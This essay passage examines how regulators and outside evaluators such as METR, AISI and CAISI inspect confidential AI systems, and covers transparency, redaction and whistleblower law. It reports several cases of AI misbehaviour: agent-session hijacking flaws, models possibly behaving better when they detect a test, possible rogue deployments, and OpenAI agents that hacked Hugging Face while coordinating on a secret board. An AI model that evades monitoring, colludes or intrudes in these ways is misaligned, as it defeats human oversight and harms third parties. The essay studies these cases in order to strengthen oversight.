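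The Commission published preliminary findings against X in July 2024. In December 2025 it fined the company €120 million, a third of it for obstructing researchers and the rest over X's blue checkmarks and advertising archive. X, Musk and the company that owns X filed three appeals on 16 February 2026, according to Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*. Five months later, X agreed to give eligible researchers free access, screen applications faster, and change its terms of service to let them scrape public posts (European Commission, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026).

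The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures. The Commission clarified several points and accepted the plan anyway. X has six months to carry it out, after which an outside auditor will check the changes. Researchers will have waited more than three years before anyone independent confirms that they have access.

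The delay is a serious weakness, but the legal duty did expose X to a fine. A company that had only volunteered to help researchers could have stopped at any time without paying anything. The fine did not cover X's recommendation algorithm, on which the Commission had demanded internal documents in January 2025, so it is weak evidence of how the law works when the material really is secret.

### Reviewers by agreement

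Developers of the most advanced models have allowed more inspection than any law has yet required. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models under voluntary agreements. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on a customer's behalf. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute, which had seen non-public details of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its safeguards and said that one finding had led it to restructure them.

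In these cases, companies fixed flaws in products in use without first revealing them to attackers. But the accounts come from the companies, which would have had less reason to write about findings they ignored.

METR's reviews of Anthropic provide better evidence, because METR published its disagreements. In October 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's first report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own contributes to a later catastrophe. According to METR (2025), reviewers read the unredacted report and a critique by Anthropic's own staff, and interviewed key employees. Both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result.

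The next review took three weeks. Anthropic shared a draft report on Claude Opus 4.6, then a new model, on 11 February 2026. A small METR team asked for more information on over two dozen points, sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February, and received a revised report on 3 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) includes a list of what changed:

- The revisions led METR to drop two objections that it had called significant, six minor ones, and one that it had already settled in private.
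- Its main objection survived. METR thought that the model might recognise when it was being tested and behave better, which would weaken Anthropic's evidence that it had no dangerous goals.
- METR also objected that the main evidence on the limits of the model's abilities was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic had gone back to those who gave worrying answers, which may have put pressure on them to change their minds.

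METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but admitted that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. It was sensible to use that evidence, but no reviewer could have had it before the release. METR does sometimes see a model earlier. Its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) mentions an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max carried out before the launch.

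In May, METR (2026) was harsher about another Anthropic report. It found that the section on the risk that Claude would automate AI research did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to update the public version.

Outsiders have also seen material that companies refuse to show their customers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge (summarised in METR's *Progress Report*, 2026). Publishing this conclusion did not help competitors, as publishing the raw reasoning would have.

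### The source code that a regulator never got

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) tried something more ambitious and failed. It oversees markets in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. Computer programs place many of the orders in these markets, and faults can be expensive. In 2012 a coding error cost the securities firm Knight Capital more than $460 million.

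In December 2015 the CFTC proposed that automated trading firms keep their source code in a repository and treat it like other business records, which staff can inspect on request. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, called this the most important part of the proposal, arguing that regulators could not reconstruct a manipulative program from market data alone. Trading firms replied that the code was their most valuable property and that hackers might steal it from the government.

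The CFTC scaled back its plan in November 2016. According to its *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), the revised plan covered only firms that traded an average of at least 20,000 contracts a day. The commissioners would have to vote before staff saw any code, and staff could then read it at the firm's offices or on computers without a network connection. Crowell & Moring's *Flash Crash Fears Subvert Trade Secret Protection of Source Code* (2016) reports that the revision passed by two votes to one.

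Commissioner Giancarlo dissented, pointing out that the CFTC could already obtain code with a subpoena, which the owner can challenge (*Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo*, 2016). The new procedure took away that chance to object and was no faster, since both required a vote of the commissioners. Giancarlo also doubted that the agency could keep the code safe. Hackers had taken 21.5 million personnel records from another federal agency, and a former employee of a banking regulator had copied thousands of files onto thumb drives that he could no longer find. The plan mentioned that staff could use offline computers, but the rule did not require them to.

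Events soon supported the worry about theft. In September 2017 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, disclosed that hackers had broken into its database of company filings (Hackett (2017), in *SEC Discloses Breach That May Have Enabled Insider Trading*). Its chairman said the intruders reached non-public information and may have traded on it (Kimpel (2017), in *Making Sense of the SEC Data Breach*). In 2019 the SEC charged a group of traders and a Ukrainian hacker, alleging profits of more than $4 million. The thieves took company announcements, not source code, but the case shows that criminals attack regulators to get commercial secrets.

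The CFTC voted three to two in the summer of 2020 to withdraw the whole proposal, and decided not to pursue rules that would make firms hand over source code without a subpoena. In dissents included in the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), Commissioner Rostin Behnam thought that dislike of a few provisions was no reason to discard the rest, and Commissioner Dan Berkovitz conceded that some provisions "may have been a bridge too far".

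The theft objection is strong against a regulator that keeps copies of everybody's code on its own network, but much weaker against inspectors who read the code on the owner's premises and leave without it. The 2016 plan let staff decide whether to work this way. The AI Act does better by requiring secure storage and deletion by law. It still doesn't require inspectors to work on site, except that police and immigration authorities that develop their own high-risk systems may keep the technical documents on their premises. A vendor could reasonably ask for the same treatment.

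Confidential material can also become public without being stolen. On 28 January 2026, Republicans on a committee of the US House of Representatives published the Commission's decision against X, including the 4.7% acceptance rate, and said they had obtained it under a subpoena. The European duty of confidentiality does not bind a foreign legislature. The harm in this case was probably small, because the Commission had to publish a version anyway and the figures were more embarrassing than valuable.

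There seems to be no public report of a model's weights or code leaking through the government institutes or METR. That is encouraging, but the record covers only a few inspectors over a few years.

### Whether inspectors understand what they see

Trading firms also told the CFTC that its staff would not understand their code, and that the code alone would not explain why a program had made a bad trade. They said engineers normally start with the log files, the program's record of what it did and when. The firms were arguing against inspection, but the CFTC accepted their point about log files and added them to the revised plan, which made the inspection more useful.

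The government institutes and METR evidently have skilled staff, since they found faults that the developers had missed. Most of the EU's 27 member states will find it harder to recruit such people for their own authorities. The law addresses this by letting the Commission hire experts, and METR already gives the AI Office technical assistance. METR has also worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and is a partner of the British institute. Hiring outside experts solves the skills problem, but regulators and companies may end up relying on the same few organisations.

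Expert inspectors also need enough time. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety organisations, then spent six days on OpenAI's premises. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board. Three people working ten hours a day for six days would have about nine seconds for each message, so the researchers must have relied on samples, software or both. They still produced a 91-page analysis, more than twice the length of OpenAI's own report.

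### Working by invitation

OpenAI requested that review and set its limits. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the outside reviewers were to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, while OpenAI's report covered what happened before and after. The reviewers could explain how the agents had cooperated, but they could not judge whether OpenAI had missed earlier warnings or how well it responded afterwards.

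According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks that for a thorough investigation, investigators would need to be able to run every model involved, read complete records of the relevant incidents, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR suggests that narrower reviews could come first, to give the public basic facts quickly. That is a fair defence of the six-day visit, provided somebody later does the fuller investigation.

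METR takes no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it accepts access to models and free use of them, which it also needs for its research. A company could withdraw both. Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication of METR's review of Claude Opus 4.6. METR attributed this to the review being a pilot and hopes to remove the veto. Still, METR shows little sign of timidity in its published reviews. It criticised Anthropic's reasoning twice in three months, and it assesses some models, such as DeepSeek's, without the developer's involvement.

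Dependence has a clearer effect on which questions get asked. METR's reviews of Anthropic began from reports that Anthropic had written, and a reviewer who checks an argument may not notice what it leaves out. In 2026 Anthropic admitted that its February risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Contractors use these platforms to rate the model's answers, and 133 million of their chats had run without the usual filters against biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk in February from very low to low. METR had been reviewing a different section of the report, so the omission was not its mistake. An inspector free to choose what to examine might have looked at the platforms, though this is not certain.

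A company may also not request an outside review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but had not done so when the report came out, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

Comparisons between companies may give too much credit for invited testing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published the same month as the Hugging Face attack, praised OpenAI for "strong external testing". It also advised the company to assess the risks of using models internally before doing so widely. Outsiders can test a model thoroughly before customers get it and still not see what its agents are doing inside the company.

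Because the Commission had legal powers, it did not need X's agreement to investigate, and X could not choose the period or veto the findings. The case also showed a regulator's weaknesses, because the Commission settled for a plan that the national regulators thought inadequate. A combination in which the regulator chooses the subject and pays experts like METR's to do the work looks more promising than either arrangement alone.

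### What the public gets to hear

An inspector who finds a serious fault and can't mention it leaves voters and customers no better off. METR was able to publish its review of Claude Opus 4.6. It had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic checked the review before publication, but the only change was to make one minor point about the model's training less revealing. METR also read all five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report and thought the removals were reasonable, except that part of one passage could have been published.

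The review also made public facts that Anthropic's report had left out. METR disclosed that Anthropic's scan for training exercises that rewarded a model for seeking power had failed on 4% of the exercises, which employees then checked by hand. METR also disclosed flaws in the method of a test that measured the model's ability to complete suspicious tasks unnoticed. Anthropic told METR that the model was probably worse at this than the published score suggested. METR worried slightly less about that ability and slightly more that other experiments contained undiscovered mistakes.

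For the Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote each company a private report. According to METR's own account in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* (2026), the companies then decided which of their non-public evidence METR could disclose, but they had no editorial control over the public version. METR added a statement that, except where noted, it had left out no redacted information important to its conclusions. Readers still can't check the missing evidence, but they know from this statement whether the conclusions depend on it.

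Inspection in confidence works only while the company lets the important evidence through, and Anthropic did not do so in METR's October 2026 assessment. The Digital Services Act avoids part of this problem by requiring researchers to promise, before they see anything, that they will publish. A platform that objects therefore has to do so at the start, when a regulator can rule on the objection. Under the AI Act, the authority decides what to announce, and the company can't stop it from naming a system that breaks the rules.

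The published METR reviews deal with catastrophic risks from a handful of leading models, so none of them would help someone whose benefits had stopped. The vendor of a fraud-scoring model has no similar reason to invite reviewers in, since few of its customers would notice if it didn't. EU inspectors could demand to see such a model, but they won't have high-risk requirements to enforce until December 2027.

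## Who decides what stays secret, and who checks

The company or agency that holds information makes the first decision about whether it is secret, and usually no inspector or judge reviews that decision. Idaho called a spreadsheet a trade secret until a court ordered disclosure, and Britain's DWP withheld text for two years before releasing it. Both claims failed because somebody spent time and money contesting them, so they are weak evidence about the claims nobody contests. If a vendor marks 100 documents as trade secrets, requesters challenge five, and three of those contain nothing secret, the share wrongly marked could be anywhere from 3% to 98%, because nobody has checked the other 95.

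Legislators have tried several ways of limiting the holder's freedom to decide.

| Device | Who can check the holder's decision | What hiding too much can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction rules in California | The Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Britain's register of algorithms | Officials in the same government | Nothing |
| The EU's database of high-risk AI | National regulators | A fine, once the high-risk rules apply |
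| Protection for insiders | The official who receives the report, or a court | Damages and legal fees, if the employer retaliates |
| A presumption against a defendant who withholds evidence | The court hearing the claim | Compensation to the claimant |

### What developers may black out

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers the most powerful AI models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The vendor of a benefits model would have no duties under this law.

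The text of *California SB 53* (2025) archived in AGORA lets a developer redact whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. A reader who sees a description such as "results of safeguard tests, removed for cybersecurity" then knows what to ask for. But the developer has to give this description only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so it is also the first to decide how much to say about its reasons.

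No official has to approve a redaction, and the developer does not have to send the state an unredacted copy. The Attorney General could presumably obtain one by subpoena, and only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty. Under the law, a large developer can be fined for failing to publish a "compliant document". A document with unjustified redactions should count as noncompliant, but no court seems to have tested that reading. The maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year, and a smaller share for larger companies.

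The best evidence on whether developers redact honestly comes from METR's mixed experience with Anthropic, which had invited the review. California could get better evidence with little effort because developers must keep the unredacted originals. If the Attorney General read 20 randomly chosen removed passages and found six unjustified, the state could estimate that roughly 30% of redactions are unjustified. Complaints alone could not provide this estimate.

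SB 53 goes further in keeping incident reports secret. A developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority. Critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Members of the public can also report incidents, which provides some check on a developer that decides an event doesn't count.

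However, the state's public records law does not cover these reports, or the summaries that large developers send the Office about the risks of using models internally. The legislature said that publishing them could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold a report while the fault remains, but the exemption has no time limit and no public interest test. A journalist can't get even a redacted copy of a report about a fault the company fixed years ago. From 2027 the Office must produce a yearly report of anonymised totals for the legislature and the governor. It can also send individual reports to them, to the federal government and to other state agencies. A developer may therefore have to answer to officials, but voters won't know which company had the incident.

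New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendments she signed in March 2026 brought it close to California's law. The original Act required developers to keep the unredacted safety protocol for as long as the model was in use and for five years afterwards (Skadden, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, 2026). That was better than California's five-year requirement, which may expire while people are still using the model. The amended Act still lets developers redact trade secrets from their transparency reports (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

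New York's main advantage is a permanent regulator. The state's Department of Financial Services will have broad powers to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A new office in the department will administer the Act, and the Attorney General can enforce parts of it (Davis Polk's *New York joins California*). The department is used to reading confidential documents because it already inspects banks and insurers. It could require developers to show it the text they redact, if its powers extend that far.

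Congress could override both states' laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that in December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". A president can't cancel a state law by order, so agencies would have to persuade a court, or Congress would have to legislate. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would override state laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September on a Senate draft that would also override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Neither draft appears to have become law by early December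 2026.

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. A federal law like the Senate draft could give officials more information and the public less, unless Congress also adopted the states' publication rules.

### Registers of systems in use

Redaction rules help people who already have a document with gaps in it. Pozen's concern about deep secrets was for people who don't know the document exists, and a public register of AI systems helps them. Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard calls for public bodies to publish a record of each algorithmic tool within its scope. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* makes this compulsory for central departments and encourages it elsewhere.

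Compliance was slow at first. The government announced the requirement in February 2024, and that November the press reported that no Whitehall department had registered a tool since. By May 2025 officials had published 36 more records, 26 of them from departments and their associated public bodies, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). The *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, a later account on the OECD's AI policy website, counts 125 records and says that by the end of 2025 departments had met a target of publishing a record for every in-scope tool they had identified by March 2025. The target did not cover their associated public bodies.

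An agency can register a tool that helps it catch rule-breakers. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency supervises the garages that carry out the MOT, Britain's compulsory vehicle safety test. It has registered the risk-rating tool it uses to decide which garages to visit first, so garages know that software influences the choice. A benefits agency that refuses to admit that it scores claims would have to explain why claimants are more likely than garages to exploit that knowledge. HMRC could not have kept refusing to confirm or deny whether it used language models if a record had already described them.

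The register still depends on departments' own judgement, because they may leave out information if publishing it could harm law enforcement or someone's commercial interests, or help people game the tool. These grounds are much the same as those in the Freedom of Information Act, but the duty to register is government policy, not statute. Someone who suspects that a department has left a tool off the register therefore has no right of appeal, unlike someone whose freedom of information request is refused, and the department faces no fine. Their best option is probably to file a freedom of information request, which again requires knowing what to ask for.

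The figure of 125 doesn't show how many tools the departments failed to identify or chose to exempt. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that in March 2026 officials analysed published records to see how well they improve public understanding and trust. That analysis may lead to clearer records, but it can't reveal missing ones. An auditor could look for omissions by comparing the register with departments' software contracts.

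Entries can also be useless. Since February 2025, Australia has required most federal agencies to publish a statement about their use of AI. A year later, *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026), from ADM+S, a research centre on automated decision-making, reported that many statements were hard to find or told readers little of value. This is evidence of poor compliance more than of deliberate concealment, though the effect on readers is similar.

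The EU's AI Act will require providers of most high-risk systems to enter them in a public database, and public authorities to register their use of such systems. An entry for the benefits model would include a short description of the data it uses and how it works. The rules on high-risk systems apply from December 2027, so it is too early to know how honestly agencies will fill in the database. A provider that fails to register could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, but each member state decides whether and how much to fine its own public authorities.

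High-risk systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control go in a non-public section of the EU database. Only the Commission and certain national authorities can read that section. If an EU country used the Home Office's model for spotting sham marriages, couples probably couldn't find it in the database. Non-public entries also omit the description of the system's data and logic that public entries include, so regulators start with less information about these systems, although they can ask for more.

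The arrangement is still better than complete secrecy, because everyone knows that a hidden section exists and a regulator outside the police force knows what is in it. The Commission could easily improve it by publishing the number of hidden entries for each country. A police force gives nothing away if the public knows that its country has 40 such systems, and a national parliament might want to ask why there are 40 when a neighbour of similar size has six.

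### Insiders

An employee may know that a register is incomplete or that a redaction hides an embarrassing result, but has usually promised to keep the employer's secrets.

American law limits that promise. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, people aren't liable under trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They can also include the secret in a court filing made under seal. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements. An employer that fails to do so can't claim extra damages or legal fees from an employee who wasn't told.

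Suppose an engineer at the benefits vendor finds internal tests showing that the model wrongly flags disabled claimants twice as often as others. This protection lets her take the tests to a civil rights agency, because the disparity could be unlawful discrimination, but not to a newspaper. If the tests show only that the model performs poorly, she may have no violation to report.

The immunity also does not always spare an employee a lawsuit. In 2016 the insurer Unum sued Timothy Loftus, an employee who had taken company documents and given them to his lawyer. Loftus asked a federal court in Massachusetts to dismiss the trade secret claim because of the immunity. The judge refused because there was not yet evidence about what the documents contained or whether he had taken them solely to report wrongdoing. An employee who eventually wins might therefore still pay a lawyer for months.

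SB 53 protects fewer people but covers reports about a wider range of dangers. It applies to frontier developers' employees whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They may also report breaches of SB 53, which presumably include unjustified redactions. If the company dismisses an employee and she shows that her report probably contributed, it must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update their directors on the reports every quarter.

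A salesperson who discovers the same danger by accident has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, as does the benefits vendor's engineer if she works in California. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It covers more people, protecting contractors and job applicants as well as employees. It also lets people go public in some circumstances, for example when the authorities have failed to act on a report or the public is in imminent danger.

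Official channels matter because some companies have tried to keep staff from using them. In 2024 the press reported that OpenAI had made departing staff promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after the reports. Whistleblowers then complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get its consent before telling regulators anything confidential. The complaint is only an allegation, but if it describes the terms correctly, OpenAI claimed far more secrecy than the law allows. Outsiders learned of the terms only because insiders disclosed them.

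### A price for refusing

A court can also let the holder of a secret decide whether to disclose it, but put the holder at a disadvantage for refusing. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) updates the rules on compensation for defective products and treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that go on the market from 9 December 2026.

A claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, but only as much as is necessary and proportionate. The judge takes trade secrets into account and can restrict who sees them. The Directive also allows these protections for an "alleged trade secret", so the two sides needn't first argue about whether the material is secret. A company therefore loses little by claiming that too much is secret, provided it discloses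 the evidence. If it doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the company may try to rebut that presumption.

A hypothetical app, first sold in January 2027, uses AI to recommend insulin doses. On Monday a user enters her lunch and the app recommends 6 units. On Tuesday she enters the same lunch, with the same blood sugar reading, and it recommends 16 units. She injects them, collapses and spends three days in hospital. She sues for €12,000 in lost earnings and medical costs.

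The screenshots of the two recommendations make her claim plausible. She asks for the app's log of both calculations, the version of the model that made them, the company's tests of that version, and any similar complaints. The company objects that the model is a trade secret. The judge might leave out the model's weights, which the claimant doesn't need, and let her, her lawyer and an expert read the rest in confidence. According to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act* (2026), the German government's bill requires a court that restricts access to admit at least one person from each side along with the lawyers. The American "attorneys' eyes only" label is stricter because it shuts out the claimant.

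If the company still refuses, the court presumes a defect. The user must still prove that she was injured. She must also prove that the defect caused the injury, unless the injury is typical of the defect, as a collapse is after an insulin overdose. In that case the court presumes causation, and the company could rebut that presumption by showing, for instance, that she had also taken a dose by hand that morning.

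Whether the company should withhold its records depends on what they contain. Suppose her chance of winning is 10% if the records clear the app, 95% if they reveal a fault, and 90% if the company withholds them.

| What the records show | Expected payment if the company discloses them | Expected payment if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The app worked correctly | €1,200 | €10,800 |
| A fault in the app | €11,400 | €10,800 |

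A company with clean records saves €9,600 by opening them. One with bad records saves €600 by refusing, and hides the fault from other users, who may not know why they fell ill. The presumption is fair to the parties, because a company that refuses even when its records would be kept strictly confidential is more likely to have something to hide. But the presumption only helps compensate this claimant, and doesn't help anyone else learn what went wrong. The ruling on the Houston teachers' scores similarly left the vendor's trade secrets intact.

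Hundreds of claims would change the calculation only if other users found out and sued. A fine for ignoring the order would be a more reliable deterrent. The Directive's preamble leaves such sanctions to EU member states, as well as details such as how specific a request for evidence must be.

Even if the company discloses everything, the model may be too complex for the claimant to prove her case. The Directive then lets her succeed by showing that proof is excessively difficult and that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI works. This partly addresses the problem in *Chubbs*, where a defendant had to say why he needed code he had never seen.

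Nobody can yet know how often companies will refuse, or how many alleged secrets will turn out to be ordinary documents. States will have to publish final judgments from their higher courts, which should eventually provide some evidence. Germany's parliament passed its law in October (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*), but Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). An EU directive normally binds private companies only through national law, so an injured Austrian may have to wait for the new procedure.

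The Directive also compensates only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. A person whose benefits stop, or who loses a job or a loan because of a biased model, usually suffers none of these. A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI in a wider range of damages claims, and presume that a defendant who refused had breached its duty of care. The Commission withdrew it in 2025.
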